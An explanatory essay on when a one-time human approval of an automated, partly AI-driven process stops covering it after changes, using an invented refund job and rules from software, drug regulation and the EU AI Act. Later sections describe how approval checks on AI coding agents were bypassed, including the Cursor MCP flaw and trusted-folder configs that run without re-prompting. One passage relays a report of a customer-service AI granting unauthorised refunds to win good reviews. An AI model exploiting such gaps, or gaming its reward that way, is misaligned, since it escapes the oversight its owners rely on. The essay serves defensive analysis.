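# Whether a One-Time Human Approval Still Covers an Automated Process After Its Code Changes

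## What does a person approve when they approve an automated process?

Much software runs on a timer with nobody watching. Before such a process starts, someone with the authority to do so usually approves it, meaning they decide that a stated thing may run or be released. Later, developers edit its code, suppliers update the parts it relies on, or someone adjusts a setting. Software teams, drug regulators, government security offices and AI companies have different rules for whether the first approval still holds after such changes, partly because "approved" can mean several things.

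An invented example makes the differences easier to see. An online shop has a refund job that runs at 02:00 each night. It uses a language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) to read customers' refund requests, pays those under €50 and sends the rest to a person. A manager approved it on 2 March. Over the following months, six things change:

- **A.** A developer rewords a message in the job's log, the file that records what it did.
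- **B.** The finance team raises the limit from €50 to €500.
- **C.** A developer updates a software library, a package of ready-made code that the job uses.
- **D.** The supplier replaces the language model with a new one under the same name.
- **E.** An AI agent rewrites the payment code to run faster, and the tests pass.
- **F.** An administrator gives the job access to customers' bank details.

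Most people would say the manager's approval still covers A but not F. The cases in between are harder to judge, mainly because nobody wrote down what the manager was agreeing to.

### Four things the manager might have approved

The manager may have approved **only that night's run**. Some systems work this way. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform where AI agents help scientists with computing workflows, and at its "approve" setting the user has to confirm every workflow submission. If the manager meant this, the six changes don't matter, because the job needs a new approval on the second night even if nobody has changed it. That rule is sensible when a scientist is sitting at a screen, but it defeats the purpose of a job meant to run while people sleep.

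The manager could have approved one exact version of the code. Programmers save versions as commits, which are snapshots of a project's files at one moment, with a note of who saved them and when. Git, the usual tool for this, labels each commit with a hash, a short value computed from the contents, which in practice changes whenever the contents do. The shop's systems could check before each run that the hash matches the approved commit.

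*Loop Engineering* (Pang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a company, MewDesign, that ties each human approval in its AI coding workflow to an exact version of the code. Each approval records who gave it and when, the action, target, version and scope it covers, and whether the workflow has already used it. If the current commit differs from the one in the record, the approval is void. On one afternoon a person approved a commit at 13:52, and by 14:16 the workflow had released it to a test environment and confirmed that it was running there. At 14:59 further review produced a new commit. The workflow discarded the old approval and test evidence without anyone having to judge whether the new commit was close enough to the old one. About an hour later it stopped again because the automated checks still related to an earlier state of the code. This is one episode at one company, and the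 system's main designer did the audit, so it is evidence that the rule can work but not much evidence about how reliably it does.

Under this rule, the refund job stops for the most trivial change on the list and may keep running after two of the most serious. Change A voids the approval because rewording a log message alters the hash, as rewriting the payment code would. Change D leaves the approval standing because the model runs on the supplier's computers and the shop's own files stay the same. Change F may also leave it standing, if the administrator grants the access in the customer database and not in the code.

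A person may be approving a process with a purpose and limits. The manager probably doesn't read code, and probably thought they were approving something like "the job pays small refunds overnight, and a person looks at the big ones". Drug manufacturing has a formal version of this idea. The European Commission's rules on good manufacturing practice, in an annex on qualification and validation, define a "design space" as the combination of materials and process settings that a manufacturer has shown to assure quality and that a regulator has assessed and approved. Working inside that space doesn't count as a change, but moving outside it does and would normally start a new regulatory process.

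By that standard, the approval covers A but clearly not B. It doesn't cover F either, because the job did its work without bank details before. *Delegation Rights* (2026), on AI agents that act inside people's accounts, argues that authorisation should be specific to a task, so that permission for one workflow doesn't become a general licence to act in the account. The approval still covers C and E if the job does what it did in March, which somebody has to check.

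D is harder to judge because its purpose and its limit in euros are unchanged. But a design space has to be supported by evidence, and any evidence the manager saw in March was about the old model. Suppose the job relies on the model to pick out the amount of each claim, and the new model sometimes reads €480 as €48. The limit is still in the code, but it no longer reliably stops claims that exceed it. If the shop applied the drug rule, it would treat D as outside the approval until someone had tested the new model.

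The manager may also have approved certain kinds of changes in advance, which IT departments call standard changes. Metro State University's *Change Enablement* describes them as low-risk, routine and documented, with no new assessment each time. Stanford University has stricter criteria. To qualify, a change must be repeatable with no deviation and must already have gone through the normal process at least three to five times without trouble.

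On 2 March the manager might have told the developers that they could reword messages and install library updates that pass the tests without coming back for approval. That would cover A and C but not B or F, and it would cover D only if the manager had thought about the supplier. Whether it covers E depends on the wording. "Anything that passes the tests" would include E, but that wording permits much more than it seems to, since tests check only what somebody thought to test. Stanford's rule would probably exclude E, because a fresh rewrite of payment code isn't a repeat of anything.

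The table shows whether the approval of 2 March still covers the job after each change.

| Change | One run | One version | Purpose and limits | Class of future changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Log message | No | No | Yes | Yes, if the class includes wording |
| B. Limit of €500 | No | Only if the limit sits outside the code | No | No |
| C. Library update | No | Only if the version leaves out the library's exact release | Yes, if the job behaves as before | Yes, if the class includes tested updates |
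| D. New model, same name | No | Yes | Doubtful until someone tests the model | Only if the manager foresaw it |
| E. Rewrite by an AI agent | No | No | Yes, if the job behaves as before | Only if the class includes rewrites |
| F. Bank details | No | Only if the access sits outside the code | No | No |

The columns differ on the scope of the approval: the versions, actions, data, conditions and period that it covers. The approval is stale if the job keeps running on it after a change has taken the job beyond that scope. Managers seem most likely to have had purpose and limits in mind, but an exact version is easiest for a computer to check. An organization that checks the version and assumes this captures the manager's intention will get D wrong.

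### Change control, re-approval and release authorisation

These three terms often blur together, though they have different jobs.

Change control is how an organisation notices changes and decides what to do about them. In the European Commission's definition, qualified people from the relevant disciplines review proposed or actual changes that might affect whether a process still counts as validated. They aim to determine whether action is needed and to document that the process remains validated. CSF Tools' *CM-3* sets out a US government security control for information systems, under which the organisation first decides which types of change to control. It then reviews each proposed change of those types for its effect on security, approves or rejects it, documents the decision, makes the change if approved, and keeps the records. The refund team could decide at the first step not to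 control changes to log wording, and then A would need no decision from anyone.

Changes to things other than code can fall under change control too. PIC/S's *Annex 22*, a draft rule on AI in drug manufacturing, would cover the tested model, the system around it and the whole process it serves. The manufacturer would have to document any change, work out whether the model needs retesting, and fully justify a decision not to retest. Under a rule like that, D can't slip past just because the shop's files are the same. (The draft would also keep language models out of critical uses altogether, a position that the European Medicines Agency was reassessing in mid-2026, according to GMP Publishing's *Annex 22*.)

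Re-approval is a new decision about the process as it now stands. It is one possible result of change control, and shouldn't be the usual one for small changes. The organisation compares the new version with the approved baseline, which is the version and conditions the approver accepted. If the change is material, meaning large enough under a stated rule to require a new approval, the organisation goes back to the approver so that a person judges what is actually running. In an emergency, such as a service that is down, Stanford lets staff make the change first and have it reviewed and approved afterwards.

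Release authorisation is the decision to put a particular version into use, which is separate from the decision to accept the code. A colleague can read the rewritten payment code in change E on Monday afternoon and accept it as correct, and the manager can still refuse to let it pay real customers that night. Pang and colleagues report that at MewDesign, an approval for the test environment never counts for production (the live system that customers use), and people make the production decision themselves.

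The purpose of release authorisation is to make someone answerable for the consequences. *Security authorization to operate*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines the US government's version as a senior official's decision to let a system operate and "to explicitly accept the risk". Guidance from NIST (2021) requires this authorisation for systems that continue to operate as well as for new ones.

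NIST also records a second meaning of "authorization", the granting of access privileges to a user, program or process. In Change F, an administrator can authorise the job in this second sense, by giving it access to bank details, even though nobody senior has accepted the risk of a refund job that holds them.

### AI agents, and runs with nobody present

OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* defines agents as systems that independently accomplish tasks on a person's behalf. In an agent, a language model controls the steps by deciding what to do next, choosing the tools and recognising when the work is done. An application that calls a model but doesn't let it control the steps is not an agent. So the refund job of 2 March isn't one, assuming that ordinary code decides who gets paid and the model only reads the requests. The system that rewrote the payment code in change E is one.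 If a later version of the refund job let the model decide whether a customer deserves a refund, the job would become an agent too, perhaps under the same name and limit. OpenAI gives refund approval as an example of a decision that suits agents, but it also recommends involving a person in large refunds and payments until confidence in the agent has grown.

Approving the code an agent writes is also different from approving the actions it takes. While writing code, an agent may run commands and read files, and these actions can do harm that leaves no trace in the finished code. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% still often approved at least one type of agent action without looking closely. The sample wasn't representative and the answers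 were self-reported, so the exact figure deserves some caution. Still, a reviewer who says that E "looked fine" may well mean the code, and may have paid little attention to what the agent did while writing it.

Some of this vagueness is tolerable when a person runs the process by hand. Someone who starts the refund job manually after change B will probably notice a €430 payment going out and stop it. But the first run after a change is usually unattended, like the other runs, so no one is there to ask. If 100 requests a night fall between €50 and €500, at an average of €200, the first run under the new limit pays out €20,000 that a person would previously have checked, before anyone arrives at work.

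Products for this kind of work are now common. Anthropic's *Introducing routines in Claude Code* (2026) announced automations that a user of the company's coding agent configures once and that then run hourly, nightly or weekly. Anthropic now calls them scheduled tasks. According to its current instructions, each run makes a fresh copy of the code and normally starts from the project's main line of work. If the refund job ran this way, the 02:00 run would use the latest commit on that line, even if the manager didn't know about it. Anthropic also states that the saved instructions "can't act as approval or consent" for what the agent does during a run. A second AI model allows or blocks actions in the user's absence. Some runs stop and wait for an answer, but nobody would be there to give one at 02:00.

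Checking the next morning may not reveal a problem. In Anthropic's product, the status "Succeeded" means that a run ended without a reported failure, and the user has to open the transcript to find out whether the work was done properly. Mistakes can therefore accumulate unnoticed. Virtuwise's *The Quiet Catastrophe* relays a CNBC report of a customer-service AI that granted unauthorised refunds to get good reviews, and of a wider worry that small errors like this can grow for weeks before anyone notices. The anecdote is second-hand, but the mechanism is plausible. Somebody at the shop made or requested changes A, B, C, E and F, and could choose to stay up for the first run. With D, the supplier makes the switch, so the shop may not know there is a first run to watch.

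## What is the approval attached to?

At 02:00, the shop's systems can only compare some feature of the refund job with what they stored when the manager approved it on 2 March. They cannot check what the manager had in mind. The feature they compare, called the binding, could be the job's name or folder, its exact contents, the identity of whoever signed it, or the list of things it is allowed to do.

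An approval's binding (how the system recognises the approved job) may not match its scope (what the manager agreed to). Suppose the manager approved small refunds, and the system recognises the job by its name. If someone raises the limit to €500, the job is out of scope but keeps running under the old approval because its name hasn't changed. If the system checks the job's exact contents instead, even rewording a log message stops the job, though the manager wouldn't have cared about that change.

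Much of the practical experience with bindings comes from application control, in which an organisation lists the programs that may run on its computers and blocks the rest. *Guide to Application Whitelisting* (Sedgewick, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2015) compares several ways of recognising a listed program, and most of its points also apply to a job like this one.

### Names and folders

To bind an approval to a name, the system stores the words "refund job" when the manager approves the job. Before each run, it finds the job with that name and starts it without checking its code or settings. The approval therefore survives every edit to them. It lapses only when someone renames the job, even though renaming is among the most harmless changes.

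Sedgewick and colleagues consider a filename too general to use on its own, because a file keeps its name even if someone has replaced or infected it. Approving a folder is broader still, since everything in it may run, including files added later. They call this very weak by itself, but stronger if only authorised administrators can add or change files there. The advantage is that nobody has to update the list after each patch. In its current guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate, a government security agency, similarly accepts folder rules if file permissions prevent unauthorised changes, but not rules based on file names or package names.

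If the approval is attached to a protected folder, its reliability depends on who can write to that folder. At the shop, the developers can, and the AI agent that rewrote the payment code probably can too, so the manager would be relying on all of them.

Names of people and teams have the same weakness. In Gerrit, a code review tool, a project's approval rules can refer to a group of users by name, but the documentation advises against this because if someone renames the group, a different group can take the old name and inherit its exemptions. The documentation recommends a permanent identifier instead, but notes that this makes the rule harder for people to read.

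### Exact contents

With this binding, the job runs only if the hash of its files still matches the one the system stored at approval. The files' names and locations make no difference.

A drawback of hash rules is that someone must update them with every new version of the file, as Microsoft's *Select the types of rules to create* points out. If nobody does, the job stops working.

Sedgewick and colleagues also warn that an old version can still run if its hash stays on the list after developers find a security flaw in it. Someone could reinstall the flawed March version of the refund job, and it would pass the check.

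Many products reduce the upkeep of a list of approved file hashes by letting an administrator name a "trusted updater", such as the program that installs patches. The product then automatically adds the hash of any file that the updater creates or changes. The administrator has in effect approved the updater, so a new hash on the list does not mean that anyone approved the file's contents.

A hash covers only the files it was computed from. If a job is set to fetch the newest release of some tool each night, the hash of its settings file stays the same even when the tool changes.

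### A signer or publisher

A software publisher can sign a file with a secret key, and anyone can then check who signed it and whether it has changed since. A system that ties approval to the publisher stores the publisher's identity. The approval then covers any later version with a valid signature from the same publisher. It lapses if the file is unsigned, if someone has altered it after signing, or if the publisher switches to a new key.

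Microsoft's *Understanding the publisher rule condition in AppLocker* describes publisher rules as easier to maintain than hash rules, though they work only for signed files. The drawback, according to Sedgewick and colleagues, is having to assume that everything from a trusted publisher is trustworthy. An organisation may want only one of a company's products, and old versions with known flaws also have valid signatures. AppLocker can narrow a rule by product name and version number, and the Australian Signals Directorate expects a publisher rule to combine the publisher's name with the product's.

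The refund job is in-house software, so the publisher would be the shop's own development team, using a key that the shop issues to it. The team's signature shows that the team released this version, and doesn't show that the manager agreed to it. One remedy that Sedgewick and colleagues mention is for the organisation to add a second signature of its own as a mark of approval. That works, but somebody then has to sign every version, which brings back most of the upkeep of a hash. (Signatures can also protect the record of an approval, which is a separate use.)

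For programs in general, they found that signatures and hashes together usually give the most accurate control. When a patch arrives, the organisation checks its signature to confirm that it is genuine, then adds its hash to the list.

### A list of powers

The last binding attaches the approval to what the code may do, regardless of how the code is written. The system stores the list of data and actions that the approver accepted. When a new version arrives, the system compares the data and actions it requests with that list. If the version requests nothing new, it runs; otherwise, the system stops it and asks for approval.

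*Extension Permissions*, from Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, explains that a browser extension normally updates itself without asking the user. If a new version has greater privileges than the user has granted, Chrome disables the extension until the user accepts them. Chrome decides what counts as greater by comparing the warnings it would show the user, not the raw permissions. An update can therefore add a permission that Chrome considers harmless without disabling the extension, because that permission has no warning. It can also add access to one page of a website if the user has already accepted access to the whole site.

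Chrome keeps a record of the permissions a user has accepted, even after the extension stops using them, so an approval can outlast the need for the permission, possibly by years. Suppose version 1 of an extension has a certain permission, version 2 drops it and version 3 takes it back. Anyone who installed version 1 gets version 3 without being asked again, while anyone who started with version 2 has to approve the permission.

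An approval attached to a set of permissions still applies after any code change that stays within them, so it also covers new uses of those permissions that the approver may not have intended. For example, a browser extension allowed to read every page a user visits could start doing something quite different with those pages without any change to its list of permissions.

It can also cause problems for developers. Idrees (2025), in *My extension is getting disabled when I do an update*, complained that a small bug fix had disabled an extension for its users, and insisted that the update asked for no new site access. A reply on the same mailing list pointed out that the release had added access to an address on the user's own computer. Developers often use such addresses for testing, so it was probably left in by mistake. If so, Chrome had detected an expansion that the developer hadn't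 noticed.

In *I lost 50,000 Chrome extension users after adding required permissions*, Maddock reported losing those users within a few days, compared with about 700 uninstalls on an average day. The added permission was substantial, covering settings for cookies, the microphone and the camera, among other things. Some users presumably read the warning and refused, while others may just have found the extension switched off and left it that way, but the total doesn't show how many did each.

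### The refund job under each binding

The table is based on a few assumptions. The refund limit and the list of library releases are stored in the job's own files, while its access to customer data is set in the customer database. The development team signs each release. The approved list of powers includes paying refunds of up to €50 and names the customer data that the job may read. The system checks both against what the job can actually do.

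| Change | Name or folder | Exact contents | Signer | List of powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Log message | Runs | Stops | Runs if the team signs it | Runs |
| B. Limit of €500 | Runs | Stops | Runs if the team signs it | Stops |
| C. Library update | Runs | Stops | Runs if the team signs it | Runs, unless the library needs new access |
| D. New model, same name | Runs | Runs | Runs | Runs |
| E. Rewrite by an AI agent | Runs | Stops | Runs if the team signs it | Runs |
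| F. Bank details | Runs | Runs | Runs | Stops |

Only the check on contents stops E, and only the check on powers stops F. The shop could use both and stop everything except D, but it would also have to stop for the log message. Both checks miss D because the supplier's model is neither in the job's files nor on its list of powers.

Some of the entries depend on how the approval is set up. If the list of powers includes "pay refunds" without specifying an amount, B runs. The signer column depends on what signing involves. If a build system automatically signs whatever passes the tests, it will sign E within minutes without any person looking at it.

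### Code review and the moving target

Code review has the most developed rules for approvals tied to exact contents, because proposed code keeps changing during review. On GitHub, a site for storing and reviewing code, a developer makes edits on a branch, a separate line of work, then opens a pull request to merge them into the main line. The reviewer sees the diff, which lists the lines added and removed, and approves it.

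GitHub's *About protected branches* explains that the site records the state of the diff when someone approves a pull request. A project can turn on a setting that dismisses the approval as stale if the diff changes, and then nobody can merge the pull request until someone approves it again. If the setting is off, a reviewer can approve the refund job's new payment code at 15:00, the AI agent can add another commit at 16:00, and the approval still counts.

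OpenSSF, an open-source security foundation, recommends in *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved* turning on the setting that requires a new approval when code changes after review. Without it, a developer can merge code that differs from what the reviewer accepted, either by mistake or by deliberately changing it just before the merge. Still, OpenSSF rates the problem as low severity.

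A diff can also change meaning when nobody has touched the branch, because it compares the branch with the merge base, the latest commit that the branch and the main line have in common. If the merge base moves, the diff the reviewer saw may no longer show what merging will do. In 2023 GitHub extended its optional dismissal of stale approvals to cover merge base changes after the review. Approvals usually survive if the change introduces nothing new.

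GitHub closed two other gaps in the same announcement. Previously, it could add together approvals from separate pull requests if they pointed to the same commit and the same target, so a branch could be merged even if no single pull request had enough approvals. An approval now counts only on the pull request where the reviewer gave it. Users had also been able to create the final merge on their own computers and include unreviewed changes. On branches with the relevant protections, such a merge must now match the one GitHub would generate.

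Dismissing every approval after a change is a nuisance when many people have to approve. If five reviewers have accepted the payment code and the developer then corrects one line, all five have to approve it again. As a compromise, GitHub lets a project require approval of the latest push (the most recent upload of commits) from someone other than the person who made it. The earlier approvals stay in force, so only one new approval is needed. But GitHub advises dismissing stale approvals if a project is worried about people adding unapproved content to approved pull requests. That seems right, since the last reviewer may look only at the last change, and the other four haven't seen it.

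By default, these restrictions do not apply to administrators. A project can extend them to administrators, and probably should for payment code.

#### When the proposal hasn't changed

An approval can lapse even when the proposed edits haven't changed. The usual cause is a rebase, in which a developer moves a branch onto a newer version of the main line. Suppose the AI agent's rewrite changes 40 lines, and a colleague then merges an unrelated fix to the shop's website. The developer rebases the branch to include that fix. The 40 lines are the same, but the commits have new hashes, because a commit's hash depends on its history as well as its contents. Under a rule like MewDesign's, which voids an approval whenever the commit changes, the reviewer would have to read the same 40 lines again.

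GitLab, a competitor of GitHub, removes approvals by default when someone adds changes, so its users often met this problem. GitLab's *Smarter approval resets in merge requests* describes authors having to seek approval again "even when functionally nothing has changed". To address this, GitLab computes an identifier from the edits, called a patch ID, and resets approvals only if the ID changes, according to its *Merge request approval settings*. In the example, the 40 lines give the same patch ID before and after the rebase, so the approval stands. According to GitLab's *Feedback* page on the change, the company delivered it in full in version 16.7. Graphite's *dismiss-stale-approvals* (2024) brings a similar check to GitHub as an add-on.

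The method isn't exact. GitLab's *Do not reset merge request approvals when doing a rebase* describes a customer's complaint that merging in the main branch sometimes reset approvals and sometimes didn't. The explanation was that such a merge can shift the edited code enough to change the patch ID.

Keeping an approval because the diff is unchanged carries a more serious risk. OpenDev's *Support copying of approvals on trivial rebase*, which describes the corresponding Gerrit feature, warns that the feature may let a bad rebase through. The same edit can behave differently when the code around it changes. Suppose the 40 lines call a function that returns the refund in euros, and a colleague has meanwhile changed it to return cents. The diff is the same, but the job now pays out a hundred times too much.

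Gerrit has sensible defaults for this. A reviewer's approval carries over when the edits are the same and the rebase caused no conflicts. Automated test results carry over only if the underlying code is also the same, so the tests normally run again after a rebase. The reviewer doesn't have to reread anything, and the tests might catch the cents problem. A reviewer's veto carries over more readily than an approval, blocking every later version until the reviewer changes it.

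Another way to spare reviewers is to ask only the people whose part has changed. GitLab can be set to remove approvals from a file's designated owners only when a later commit changes their files. GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets* describes a related option, which requires approval from particular teams when a pull request changes particular files. The shop could make the finance team the owner of the file that contains the refund limit. Finance would then have to approve B but not A.

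### A draft check on powers for AI workflows

GitHub is also developing a check on powers for GitHub Agentic Workflows, its product for automated jobs that use AI agents. Someone writes a workflow, and a compiler translates it into a lock file, which the system runs. GitHub's *Safe Update Specification* (2026), a working draft from July, defines which changes the compiler should bring to someone's attention.

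Each lock file lists the secrets and actions that the workflow uses. Secrets are stored passwords and keys. Actions are ready-made components, each kept in a repository, which is a project's store of files. When someone compiles a new version, the compiler compares its list with the one in the previous lock file, which serves as the approved baseline. It flags any new secret, apart from seven standard ones, and any added or removed action repository, apart from a set that GitHub trusts. It also flags a workflow that replaces its ordinary pull-request trigger with one that the draft treats as a security escalation, but it doesn't flag a workflow that adds the second trigger and keeps the first.

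The compiler must not flag a new version of an action from a repository already on the list. So although the compiler checks powers, this part of the approval is attached to the repository's name. If the refund job used an outside action to email its nightly report, that action could go from version 1 to version 7, with entirely new code, and the compiler would not flag the change. This rule is understandable, since actions are updated often and the new version has access to the same secrets as the old one. But those secrets may be valuable, and the new code can use them differently.

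The compiler can also miss Change F. If the job needs a new database key to read bank details, the compiler flags the key. But if the administrator instead gives the existing key access to those details, the list of secrets stays the same, so the compiler flags nothing.

The check only warns, and the compiler still writes the new lock file. GitHub's stated aim is to be secure by default while keeping the output usable. The draft proposes that the warning should also prompt any AI agent doing the compiling to review the flagged changes and add a note to the pull request. Whoever reviews that pull request then decides whether to accept the changes. If the reviewer misses the note and someone commits the lock file, the new secret normally becomes part of the approved baseline, and the next compilation doesn't mention it.

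Developers can also turn off the check in two ways. An "approve" option skips it for a whole compilation, so a developer who means to accept one new secret also accepts every other flagged change. Turning off strict mode in a workflow's own file normally disables the check too, so whoever edits the workflow can remove the safeguard in the same edit.

### A flaw in Cursor

Cursor, a code editor built for programming with AI, can connect to outside programs through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for giving AI systems tools. It asks the user to approve each connection. In versions up to 1.2.4, someone with write access could replace an approved connection with a harmful one without the user seeing a new prompt, according to MITRE's *Cursor's Modification of MCP Server Definitions Bypasses Manual Re-approvals* (2025), the official record of the flaw CVE-2025-54136. This was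 possible because Cursor checked only the connection's name, according to heise online's *MCPoison*.

The flaw's severity score in the record is 7.2 out of 10, which counts as high. An attacker first needed access to a shared project or to the user's machine, and an assessment attached to the record in early August 2025 listed no known exploitation.

According to Check Point Research's *CVE-2025-54136*, the firm told Cursor about the problem on 16 July 2025, and a corrected version came out on 29 July. In the firm's tests of that version, any edit to the configuration, even an added space, triggered a new approval prompt. Cursor had gone from tying approval to a name to tying it almost to the configuration's exact contents, accepting some pointless prompts as a result.

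### Does trusting a folder cover what arrives later?

Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI ask users whether they trust a project's folder when they first open it. If the user says yes, the agent loads the project's configuration, which can include instructions to start other programs. *Approve Once, Exploit Forever*, by the AI security company Mindgard, reports that all three agents could act on later changes to that configuration without asking again. Mindgard told the three companies in February 2026. All three closed the reports without treating the behaviour as a security flaw, and Google labelled it intended.

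The makers' main argument is that the user's approval also covers later changes to the project. Immersive Labs' *Claude Code RCE Vulnerability* reproduces a reply to another report of this kind, in which Anthropic says that trust in a folder covers the project's configuration and whatever the user later brings into the folder, including other branches. On this view, the prompt is not meant to prevent harmful changes to a project the user already trusts. Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* reports that Anthropic took the same position in response to researchers at Adversa AI, saying that accepting the prompt is consent to everything the project ships. Anthropic also told Mindgard that it expects users to rely on code review to catch bad changes.

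OpenAI's reviewer also objected on practical grounds that prompting on each change could cause approval fatigue, where people see so many requests that they stop reading them. If every developer tool prompted separately, users could get several prompts for one edit. The survey by Wu and colleagues gives the worry some support.

Mindgard replies that people approved what they saw. The prompt appears once, for one set of files, with no mention of future ones. The people who can edit those files also change, so trust that a user gives in January extends to a contractor who joins in July. Code review may not help much, because a reviewer can easily miss one changed word in a forty-file pull request, especially if they don't know that the word controls which program starts. On prompt fatigue, Mindgard argues that this kind of configuration rarely changes once a project is running, and expects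 most users to see no prompts in an ordinary week.

Mindgard gives no data for that last estimate, which matters a good deal. It is plausible for a settled project with a few tools, but a team that changes its agents' tools every few days would see many more prompts, especially if an added space were enough to cause one. The lesson from rebasing may help. An agent could compare the programs the configuration would start and ignore changes to the configuration's layout.

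Both sides cite Microsoft's editor VS Code in their favour. In the reply that Immersive Labs reproduces, Anthropic points out that VS Code doesn't repeat its folder prompt when new content arrives. Mindgard points out that VS Code does require confirmation when someone changes the configuration of an MCP connection. Both can be right, because these are separate prompts. VS Code attaches trust to the folder itself, but prompts again for the few files that can start a program.

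The other products already have parts of this arrangement. Anthropic's documentation describes an approval prompt for a project's MCP connections, separate from the one for the folder, but Mindgard reports that changing a connection while keeping its approved name didn't trigger the prompt. Datadog Security Labs report that Codex now requires the user to review and approve hooks, commands that run automatically at set points in an agent's work. An organisation can also lock Claude Code's settings centrally and switch off automatic approval of project connections on all its machines, though an Adversa AI researcher told Help Net Security that they rarely see anyone do so.

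The critics have the better argument about files that start programs. There are few of them, a change to one can matter a lot, and Cursor and VS Code show that asking for approval again is practical. The makers' rule makes more sense for the rest of a project, where prompting on every edit would be unworkable. It also amounts to trusting a protected folder, which Sedgewick and colleagues accept, provided that someone controls what goes into it. The shop would therefore need its reviewers to read every change to the agent's configuration before it reaches the main branch, because if they skim those files to get to the payment code, the shop is running tools that nobody has approved.

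## Which changes need a new approval?

The shop's systems can detect that the refund job has changed, but not whether the change is material. Asking the manager about every change would take up their time with edits to log messages, but asking about none would let the job pay out €430 refunds that the manager never agreed to. The shop needs a rule for which changes require a new approval, and that rule can't be based on how much of the code has changed.

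### Why size is a poor test

Change B replaces 50 with 500 in one line of code, which lets the job pay refunds ten times as large without involving a person. Change E might replace every line of the payment code without changing any customer's refund.

Medical device makers face the same problem. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) explains when a manufacturer has to submit a software change for a new review. One of its examples is adding a new company logo to the background of every screen. This may require changes to many parts of the software, but it is unlikely to need a new review because it doesn't affect how the device works.

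The size of a performance gain can also be a misleading guide to whether a change needs a new approval. The FDA describes two changes that make a laboratory analyser faster. The first lets it handle 20% more samples by giving each one less time to react, and needs a new submission because the shorter reaction could make the test results wrong. The second lets it handle 5% more by moving samples through the machine more quickly, and probably doesn't need one, because faster delivery has no effect on the results.

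The size of a change still matters to an approver, because the effects of a large change are harder to work out. The FDA warns that a complete rewrite of a device's core algorithm may need a new submission even if the manufacturer claims the same performance and risks, since the rewrite may affect performance indirectly. It also suggests finding out why test scripts have changed, because major changes to them can be a sign of major changes to the software itself. That advice suits E, because passing tests are much weaker evidence if the AI agent rewrote them along with the payment code.

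So a long list of edits is a reason to look harder, but a short one isn't a reason to relax.

### Can a program compare the two versions?

A tool can sometimes compare the March version with today's version and determine whether they behave alike. For instance, it can confirm that two versions differ only in the text of a log message. But it is mathematically impossible to build a tool that does this for every pair of programs.

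No checker can always tell correctly whether two versions of the refund job pay the same refunds. If one could, you could use it to find out whether any program, P, ever finishes. You would make a copy of the refund job that first runs P, ignores its output, and then pays refunds as usual. If P finishes, the copy pays the same refunds as the original, only later. If P runs for ever, the copy never pays anybody. The checker's result would therefore show whether P finishes, but Alan Turing's work in 1936 established that no procedure can determine this for every program.

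Even a perfect checker would be of limited use, because developers usually change a program to make it behave differently. The checker would report that B changes the job's behaviour, but it would also report this for a spelling correction in an email to customers. Someone would still have to decide which changes in behaviour matter to the manager.

In practice, organisations test a sample of cases. Suppose the old payment code paid refunds under €50, and the rewritten code also pays refunds of exactly €50. Tests with claims of €20, €49 and €120 all pass because none of the claims is for exactly €50, even though many items in a shop cost that much.

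The FDA therefore gives tests a limited role. If a manufacturer decides that a change doesn't need a new submission, ordinary testing should confirm the decision, and if a result is unexpected, the manufacturer should go through the questions again. But if the manufacturer has already judged that a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, the change needs a new submission even if the test results are good.

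In the guidance, the FDA is also sceptical about estimating how likely software is to fail. Software faults are systematic, so the usual statistics for how often worn parts fail don't apply to them. If a manufacturer can't estimate the overall probability of harm, the FDA recommends judging the risk by how severe the harm would be. For E, nobody can say with much confidence whether the chance of a fault is 1% or 5%, so the shop would judge the risk by how much money a faulty rewrite could pay out before morning.

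The remaining option is to combine judgement, tests and written limits. The EU, the FDA and NIST have each published criteria that do this.

### The EU test: was the change foreseen, and what does it affect?

The EU's AI Act sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or act as safety components in regulated products. Before one of these systems goes on the market, its provider must carry out a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the Act's requirements, including those on accuracy, human oversight and documentation.

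Article 3(23) of the Act defines a "substantial modification". It is a change, made after the system is on the market or in service, that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment. The change must also do at least one of two things: affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements, or modify the intended purpose that the assessment covered. After a substantial modification, the law treats the system as a new one that needs a new conformity assessment. (A provider can use the "foreseen" condition to get some changes accepted in advance.)

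The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) define the intended purpose as the use the provider has specified in the instructions, sales materials and technical documentation, including the context and conditions of use. The refund manager's problem was that nobody wrote any of this down.

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes a retailer that buys a system to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. The system's conformity assessment covers that use. The personnel department then starts using it to judge existing staff for promotion, feeds it their attendance records and performance reviews, and adds a feature that analyses video recordings of candidates. If the assessment didn't anticipate these changes, they are likely to be a substantial modification.

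Schnurr also describes three variations on the example, and doesn't think the Act clearly settles any of them. In the first, the retailer uses the same system for all its vacancies, not just entry-level ones. In the second, it retrains the system on the latest twelve months of applications, which may slightly shift the results for different groups of people. In the third, it adjusts the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off for the shortlist through the vendor's settings page, which may change the risks even though the code and training data stay the same.

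The Act's definition and its explanatory text also differ slightly. Article 3(23) refers to a change by which compliance "is affected", while *Recital 128*, as published online by the European Commission, refers to one that "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system or software architecture. A provider that replaces the operating system and finds no problems could argue that it needs no new approval under the article, but it would probably need one under the recital. The article takes priority if the two conflict, but courts use recitals to interpret articles, so it is safer to assume that a change that may affect compliance needs a new approval.

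A new assessment doesn't have to repeat all of the old one. The Act takes its idea of substantial modification from EU product safety law, and Schnurr points out that the Commission's guide to that law doesn't require a manufacturer to repeat tests on aspects of a product that the modification doesn't affect. If the shop followed the same approach after raising its refund limit, it would have to reconsider fraud and human checks, but not whether the job still emails its nightly report.

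The Commission says in *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* that it plans to issue guidelines on substantial modification. Schnurr described them as forthcoming in June 2026, and suggests that they list changes that do and don't count as substantial, with numerical thresholds where feasible. The Commission's draft guidelines on classification cover only which systems count as high-risk, and they aren't binding.

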